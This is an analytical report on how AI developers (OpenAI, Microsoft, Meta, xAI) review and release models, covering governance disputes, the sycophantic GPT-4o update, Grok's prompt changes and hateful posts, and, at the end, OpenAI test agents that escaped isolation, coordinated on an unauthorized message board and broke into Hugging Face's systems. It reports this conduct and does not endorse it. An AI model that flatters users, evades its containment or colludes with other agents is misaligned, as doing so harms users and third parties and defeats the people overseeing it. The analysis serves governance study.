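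Testing before release can't easily show that a model's failures are very rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even that result would hold only for requests like those in the tests, and an attacker will look for different ones.

A developer could instead set a budget for warning signs, such as the number of times testers get past a model's safeguards. These events happen often enough to count, and they can be counted before anyone is harmed. But O-ring erosion was also a warning sign, and NASA kept relaxing the limit on it. A budget for warning signs is therefore likely to work only if the team that wants to launch cannot raise it.

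A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The closest case in Google's account is Android, because Google could not fix software on people's phones as quickly as it could fix Gmail. Google could still offer an update to a small share of phones first, and apps could check in with a server that switched off faulty features. A developer has no such control over weights that people have already downloaded.

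Releasing a model's weights can weaken a safeguard, as happened with Microsoft's Phi-4 models. In Microsoft's tests, the version that accepts audio inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of prompts. Instructing the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. However, people who run their own copy can leave the instruction out, so the 27% figure is more relevant to deciding whether to release the weights. A developer can learn something by offering a model through its own servers, but it has to do so before the weights are public.

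Launch reviews also work poorly for abilities that nobody discovers until after the launch. Google wants its checklist questions to come from past disasters, which keeps the list short and works well when disasters are survivable. Microsoft's triggers depend on foreseeable uses, but nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. For its most capable models, Microsoft has a separate framework based on what a model can do, such as help to make a biological weapon. Microsoft requires further review of models it rates as high or critical risk, and promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.

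That framework still depends on finding the capability in time. Microsoft acknowledges that one-off assessments work less well for AI agents, whose behavior depends on the tools and other systems they connect to, and it has expanded its post-release monitoring. A late discovery is manageable if the model runs only on the developer's servers and someone has the authority to withdraw it quickly. That person may face more resistance than a launch reviewer would, because customers will already rely on the model.

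## OpenAI's release decisions from GPT-4 to the 2025 sycophancy update

Between 2021 and 2025, OpenAI added several layers of review above the teams that train and test its models, often soon after a dispute about safety. None of these layers stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In some of the safety disputes, a plan or a warning never reached the people who should have judged it, while in others those people heard the warning but gave more weight to something else.

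### The joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and builds products on its models. In an account of its safety policies for the UK's 2023 AI summit, Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, run under procedures dating from 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or before a later product used it. Staff gave the board a written record of how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, because a product can add safeguards that the model lacks.

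The joint board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which Microsoft built into a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot became notorious in February 2023 after it told a newspaper columnist that it was in love with him. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal later reported that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been at the meeting but hadn't mentioned the test.

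Older reports support the claim that a test took place. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have used the chatbot months before the columnist did. Semafor found complaints from early testers on a Microsoft forum. One tester wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and a customer service representative there seemed not to know what the complaints were about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Microsoft's description of the joint board does not mention India.

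If these reports are right, escalation failed twice. Microsoft did not bring the test to the board, and users' complaints did not reach the executive who could have acted on them. A joint board can review only what the companies submit, and here Microsoft, which had a product to launch, decided whether to submit the test.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, and that Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI apparently could not, or did not, refuse to let Microsoft proceed.

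*OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that even the limited test in one country may not have been easy to reverse, because its results entered the data that developers use to train later models. It's hard to check how much that mattered, but it is a reason for a joint board to review small tests as well as full releases.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

The nonprofit board that governed OpenAI was responsible for keeping the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, so it needed to know what the joint board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

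A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. Murati gave much the same account under oath in 2026, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

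Accounts differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo got its review. At trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released it without one, Piedmont Exedra reported. According to AI Directory's brief summary of Murati's deposition, she sent the model to the joint board. If she did, the review took place only because she did not take Altman's word that it was unnecessary.

Thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, considers skipping the review defensible and objects only to the alleged lie about the lawyers. Someone has to decide which models are different enough to need review, and reasonable people could have disagreed about GPT-4 Turbo. But nobody above Murati could have corrected a bad decision if they believed the lawyers had made it.

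Altman testified in May 2026 to defend himself against Musk's accusations, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's side, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* adds that the India deployment was one of the red flags that had led the directors to fire Altman. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not establish who approved which model.

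The accounts that count against Altman are also not fully independent, because several of them may go back to Murati's experience. Much of what the directors knew came from her, including screenshots of her messages, and thezvi presumes that she was also a source for Hagey's article. Her sworn testimony does carry more weight than an anonymous quotation.

If the accounts are accurate, the enhancements to GPT-4 are a different kind of failure from the test in India, because the directors were told about them but given false information. Adding another level of review does not help if each level gets its facts from the same executive. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

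In November 2023 the board fired Altman. It did not explain its reasons well, partly to protect Murati as a source. Most of the employees wanted Altman back, and he soon returned as chief executive, while McCauley and another director resigned. Campbell testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked similar safety experience. Removing the chief executive was the old board's greatest formal power, but the board could not make the decision last without staff support.

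### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first safety framework on 18 December 2023, a month after the firing. Work on it seems to have begun before the firing, since Microsoft's summit paper had already mentioned a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that OpenAI was writing. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) did address one of the directors' complaints by promising to give the board documentation without being asked.

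Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Preparedness team tested models and reported every month. The Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, assessed each case the team submitted. Its chair then sent a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who made the decision. The board received a copy of the recommendation and could reverse the decision.

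The team scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. These limits resemble the ceiling in the economic models of delegation. But OpenAI's leadership also had the final say on changes to the framework, so it could raise the limits unless the board objected.

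The advisory group had little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and could make decisions without it. OpenAI allowed this because it did not want the group to be able to "filibuster", or block decisions by not finishing its work. As a result, a release could go ahead before the group had reviewed it.

OpenAI illustrated the process with two hypothetical cases, a model with a high score for persuasion and one heading for a critical score in cybersecurity. In both, the advisory group accepts the team's evidence, the leadership agrees with the group, and the board does not overrule anyone. Neither example covers a case in which the group objects and the chief executive wants to go ahead, which would be more important.

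In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this text with a second version that kept the same chain but weakened the board's role. The rules on appointing the advisory group no longer mention consulting the board, and the board can demand reports but is no longer promised documents without asking. OpenAI had planned to hold safety drills at least once a year, but the new version gives them less priority in favor of continuous adversarial testing. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. This helps a tester who raised a doubt find out whether it reached the group.

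### GPT-4o and Jan Leike's resignation

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that staff had just nine days to test the model's safety, according to sources familiar with the situation. But in a statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to snapshots of the model for several months before launch.

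Both could be true. The outsiders may have worked on early snapshots while the staff waited for a version close to the final one. Testing early versions for months can reveal many problems, but later training can introduce new ones, as OpenAI found a year later when it updated this same model. Nine days also leaves little time to fix a serious problem found in the second week. But neither account says that OpenAI skipped a test or ignored a bad result.

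Most of the OpenAI testers whom Sherwood News interviewed found the company's testing robust and well thought out overall. Outside testers are well placed to judge how seriously the company takes their work, but they may not see how much time employees get at the end of testing.

Meyer also reports that Murati frequently had to settle arguments between safety researchers and a more eager commercial team, so OpenAI's safety staff had a way to escalate disputes. If nine days was too short, the staff probably wanted more time and did not get it because of a launch date, not because of a failure in reporting or measurement.

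Jan Leike resigned that same month, a few days after the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left. The two had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under control. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for quite some time. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

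Leike clearly escalated his concerns, since he headed a safety team and had argued directly with the company's leaders over a long period. His reported complaints were about staff, money and attention, and he did not name a release that OpenAI should have delayed. They therefore make the report about GPT-4o's nine days more plausible but do not confirm it.

When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". But by August 2024, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Meyer. OpenAI was adding senior reviewers, but many of the people whose findings they would need were leaving.

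### A committee that can delay a release

Less than two weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman, the chief executive, would lead it. He already had the final say on releases, so he would have been overseeing his own decisions.

According to Peters, the committee became an independent committee of OpenAI's board in September 2024, with the authority to delay a launch. It had recommended this change itself after a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. Company leaders had to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major releases alongside the advisory group, which makes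 recommendations to the leadership.

In the fall of 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a condition for approving OpenAI's new corporate structure. The agreements require safety and security decisions to take precedence over financial interests, according to an Associated Press story that UNB carried. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that supervises the company. He is not on the company's own board, but may attend its meetings and see all its safety information.

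The committee's power to halt a release is the strongest that anyone other than the chief executive has had in OpenAI's release process, and outside officials now have an interest in it. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements confirm that the committee can delay or block a release until safeguards are in place. But he also said "we can request delays", and a request is weaker than an order if the leadership can refuse it. He would not say whether the committee had ever used its power. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" but thought the commitments might have no practical effect.

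Secrecy makes a committee's influence hard to judge. A committee that has never delayed a release may be weak, may have had no reason to act, or may have got what it wanted by asking early. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often the company changed a release plan after the committee questioned it.

### How the April 2025 update became sycophantic

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was one of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI gave some initial details in the days after it withdrew the update and a fuller account on 2 May 2025. According to the fuller account, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities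 such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give each.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

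An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63 if user approval counts for 10% of the total, but loses by 0.72 to 0.68 if it counts for 40%. Above one-third, training rewards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects partial explanations that other OpenAI staff gave at the time. Joanne Jang, who led model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Both explanations could be true, since instructions can strengthen a tendency that training produced.

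### Why the testers' doubts did not stop it

The update went through several checks before launch, and two more bodies existed that could in principle have looked at it.

| Check or body | What it covered | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good results, but no launch test for sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
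| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and questions on topics like suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities that could cause mass harm | Update probably outside its scope |
| Safety and Security Committee | Major releases | OpenAI expected a subtle update |

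OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later called that the wrong decision. Whoever made the decision therefore knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the test results. The programmer Willison likewise wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put automated tests and user trials ahead of the testers' judgment.

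The metric was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such a test.

Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. If they report unease, the chance of a problem rises from 10% to 25%. A good result in a user trial should normally lower that chance. But if flattering models pass the trial as often as honest ones, a pass doesn't change the chance that the model is flattering.

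The testers' unease deserved more weight if they rarely felt it about updates that turned out fine, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often they did. If some tester feels that every new model is slightly off, the company could hardly stop each time. It's also easier to see in hindsight which signal mattered. Still, OpenAI employed these people because they might notice what the tests missed, and its decision gave them little chance to do so.

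OpenAI also failed to escalate concerns about sycophancy earlier in the process. It had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But this work was not yet part of the launch process, and nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy. The testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If they had known that colleagues were worried about flattery, they might have reported something more specific than a feeling, which would have been harder to set aside.

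The upper layers of review probably never became involved. The second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated nine days before the rollout began, excludes most small updates and defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that praises a bad idea falls far short of that definition, even if it does so for a very large number of people.

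OpenAI had also just dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that it would handle the risk through its usage policies and its published rules for model behavior. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that he thought downgrading deception was a mistake. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to test before release. Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the April update, because the old tests measured persuasion rather than flattery. They compared the model with human writers, and a high score required the influence of someone who could sway a whole country.

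### Making behavior a reason to block

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, ordinary use had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended, a problem the tests had missed. That night the company changed the system message to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had urged impulsive actions, and restoring the old version could not undo anything users had done in the meantime.

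Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a release. The company now promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers giving direct feedback.

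A test for sycophancy mainly guards against a repeat of the same failure. The rule about testers' impressions is more important, because the next problem will probably be one that nobody has a test for. The rule also shifts the burden of proof. In April, the testers' unease had to outweigh good numbers, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that their seals would fail. Under the new rule, good numbers are no longer enough to dismiss that unease.

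The new rule will delay some updates that are fine. With the invented rates above, testers would object to 24 of every 100 updates, of which 18 would be fine and 6 would have a real problem. If each objection leads to an extra week of testing that finds any real problem, the rule is worthwhile as long as releasing a bad update does more harm than three weeks of unnecessary delay. The rule would also miss 4 of the 10 bad updates because the testers would notice nothing wrong.

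In its account of these changes, OpenAI commits to explicitly approving a model's behavior before each launch, but it does not say which person or body will give that approval, and it does not give testers the right to hold an update themselves. Testers can now cite a written commitment, but they still have to persuade whoever decides, and that person may also be the one who wants to launch.

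## Risk review by product teams at Meta and prompt changes at xAI

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was letting its product teams make more of the decisions about risk while OpenAI was adding reviewers above its teams. Allyn and Bond (2025) described Meta's change in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, using internal documents that the American broadcaster NPR had obtained.

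### From human approval to a questionnaire

For years, human evaluators did almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. They checked new features for risks such as violating users' privacy, harming minors or spreading misleading content, and had to approve updates before they could reach billions of users. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, required Meta to conduct privacy reviews.

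Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system that identifies risk areas and sets requirements. The team itself checks that it has met the requirements, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those that raise new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to ask for this review. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. At Google in 2008, only about 30% of launch reviews took the lightest route.

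Meta still sets the requirements centrally, much as executives set a ceiling in economic models of delegation. But the team now supplies the facts for the decision, certifies its own compliance and judges whether its project is unusual enough to need human review. A team that misunderstands its own feature can easily get all three wrong. Privacy teams also might no longer be able to delay a launch, according to eMarketer's account of a February 2025 report in The Information.

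Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the decisions that no human had assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Each of these areas includes some trivial changes, but the process relies on a questionnaire to separate them from the serious ones.

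Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not judged mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

If Krieger is right, the economic case for delegating risk review to Meta's product teams is weak. Delegation works well when the team knows more than its superiors and wants nearly the same thing. A Meta team surely knows more about its feature, but it may know less about how the feature could hurt people, and it has a reason to launch.

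Krieger thought automation could streamline reviews if Meta did not push it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, said a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it. The objection is therefore mostly to how much Meta planned to automate and how few people would be left to disagree with a launch.

### Results that Meta has not published

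In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti wrote in a memo that Meta needed fewer people because it had moved from manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* adds that the cuts included the managers of the product risk program.

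*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) gave a fuller public account the following March. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in much of the paperwork and checks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, when problems take less work to fix than they would a week before launch. In most cases the AI does the first review, and experts double-check its work and concentrate on novel or high-impact cases. Manual processes are meant to be "the fallback — not the default".

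Protti reports better outcomes but gives no figures for missed risks or for decisions the experts reversed. The account also leaves unclear whether experts check every automated decision or only some, and checking only some could miss most serious mistakes. Suppose the system makes 27,000 decisions a year and wrongly clears a serious risk in one of every 500, or 54 in all. Auditors who examined a random 2% of the decisions and recognized every mistake they saw would expect to find about one of the 54, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

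Meta has used an automated system called RADAR to check individual software changes for faults. Nagappan (2026) reports in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000 of them into the code. RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

The low rates partly reflect which changes RADAR handled, because it is designed to accept only those that seem low-risk. A fairer comparison would use similar changes that people had reviewed. RADAR also has a safeguard that the questionnaire may lack, because its software scores the risk from the change itself and doesn't have to rely on the author's description. People also often notice faulty code quickly, but they may take years to recognize that a feature harms teenagers.

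The figures also explain why Meta wanted automation. The number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI, and a smaller share of them got a timely review. Product risk reviewers may face similar growth in their workload, and if Meta had kept human approval for everything, they might have started rubber-stamping.

Two later problems at Meta are only indirect evidence about the risk review. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a 2026 failure that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. A good risk review should catch such a flaw, but nothing public shows how Meta reviewed that feature.

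The other concerns content moderation, which judges users' posts rather than new products. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports employees' complaints that AI moderators miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, since average accuracy can improve while accuracy on difficult cases gets worse. One employee tried to raise an issue with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. If that also happens in risk review, a product team with a concern may have nobody to escalate it to.

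### Chatbot rules with central approval

Meta's chatbot rules had the kind of central approval that its product launches were losing. In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Horwitz revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff and contractors what the chatbots could say. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

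Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

Somebody had probably thought about the rules on children and accepted the result, because the rules drew fine distinctions, including a separate limit for those under 13. Each department may instead have assumed that another had checked the examples, but it is hard to see how several departments could approve such an obvious error.

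Internal messages in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico suggest that senior leaders influenced Meta's chatbot safeguards. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and that the global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed. According to a February message, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also wanted to block these chatbots, as well as explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", and in March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One wrote that staff had pushed for a way to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

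On this account, safety staff escalated their concerns, and Zuckerberg accepted some and overruled others. The evidence is second-hand, since the filing included nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, and Meta says the state chose the documents selectively. The phrase "Mark decision" is also hard to interpret, because citing it would end an argument whether or not he had considered the details, as few employees would ask him to confirm. The messages do not show whether he saw the 200-page rules.

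Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers in January 2026 until it could build a new version. In March, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about risks to children on its platforms, and Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). The verdict does not establish who was responsible for the chatbot rules.

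A mistake in central rules can affect every product that uses them, whereas a single team's mistake often stays within one feature. But central rules are quicker to correct, and Meta removed the worst passages within weeks of the first questions from Reuters. It acted because a journalist had seen the document, which the people who approved it had apparently raised no concerns about.

### Two changes to Grok that xAI disowned

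Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok's answers depend partly on its system prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt can change answers for everyone, without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

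The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that a review before a larger update reportedly missed the change. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. If the employee could change the prompt without approval, xAI should have required approval. If a reviewer overlooked one sentence in a big update, xAI needed a way to make prompt changes stand out.

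Babuschkin thought the episode showed that the system was working, because xAI let users read the prompt. That openness did help, and xAI could easily restore the old text. But users were doing the reviewers' job after the change had already affected Grok's answers.

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. This time xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

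According to IT-Online, xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

### The July failure and the promised controls

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that within days users were complaining about a published instruction for Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

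xAI apologized and blamed an update from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which it said had unexpectedly brought back some outdated instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), one of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging, so it tended to repeat and reinforce the hatred in a thread. *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025) instead describes such instructions as part of the 4 July update. If that is correct, somebody had recently chosen them. In either case, xAI did not blame an employee for acting alone, as it had in February.

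Publication did not work as intended in this early test of the controls promised in May. Willison (2025) found that the sentence about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. Staff copied the prompts to GitHub by hand, so outsiders could not be sure they were reading the instructions Grok was using. Willison suggested automating the copying.

The monitoring team, if it existed by then, was slow. The update ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the bad answers that morning and began experiments to find which instructions had caused them, so at least three hours passed before anyone switched Grok off. Someone with the authority to pause Grok could have done so first and looked for the cause afterwards.

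The additional checks are the hardest control to judge. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of senators asked xAI that month what testing it did before updating Grok and whether it had followed a different process in May. The July failure does not prove that the checks were missing, because a reviewer can approve a change to the surrounding code without realizing that it will bring back old instructions. It does show that reviewers need to test the updated chatbot as well as review edits to the prompt.

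xAI did keep publishing. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the company regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. This is a real advantage over competitors, provided that the published text matches what Grok uses.

Better control of prompts would not have solved the whole problem. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been less careful about safety in general. Musk partly agreed, writing in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behavior through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage"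 in the underlying model.

### An employee's edit and the owner's wishes

Musk's post also shows that the head of the company worked on the prompt himself. A rule requiring review of every change is difficult to apply when the reviewer works for the person making the change.

Some of xAI's official changes had aims similar to the edit it disowned in February. By April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and The Decoder thought the consistency of its new answers suggested a deliberate change. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to versions of Grok it had recreated from old prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper found that xAI had pushed the public version toward conservative positions, sometimes in direct response to Musk's complaints.

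None of this contradicts Babuschkin's statement that Musk was not involved in February, since an employee can guess what the owner would like without being told, and may guess too crudely. But this does make the case weaker evidence against team-level decisions, because a second reviewer might have rejected the edit as clumsy or might have made the same guess and approved it. Some evidence also points the other way. When Grok 4 began searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, xAI instructed it to rely on its own analysis and published the change.

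Later reports suggest that safety concerns had little influence at xAI. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* reports that two former employees told The Verge the company disregarded safety. They spoke after people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualized images, including some of real women and minors. One said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged". Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that Musk told staff in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". Musk's remark was public, but the former employees were anonymous and may have had grievances.

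Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company and says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that it was neglecting safety in Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. If a court accepts this account, xAI fired an employee who was trying to escalate a warning, a separate problem from the employee who changed a prompt without asking.

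## Warnings that were not escalated before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had been noticing warning signs since late May. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a launch review would not have caught it. The decisions that mattered were whether staff let the tests continue and whom they told about the warning signs.

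The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

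### From the first sighting to the discovery

In August, OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to reconstruct roughly who knew what.

| Date | Who | What they could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | A scan of the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
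| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | A crashed internal service, over which agents had gained administrator-level control | Rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw they had found |
| 7 July | OpenAI does not say | A repaired service | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
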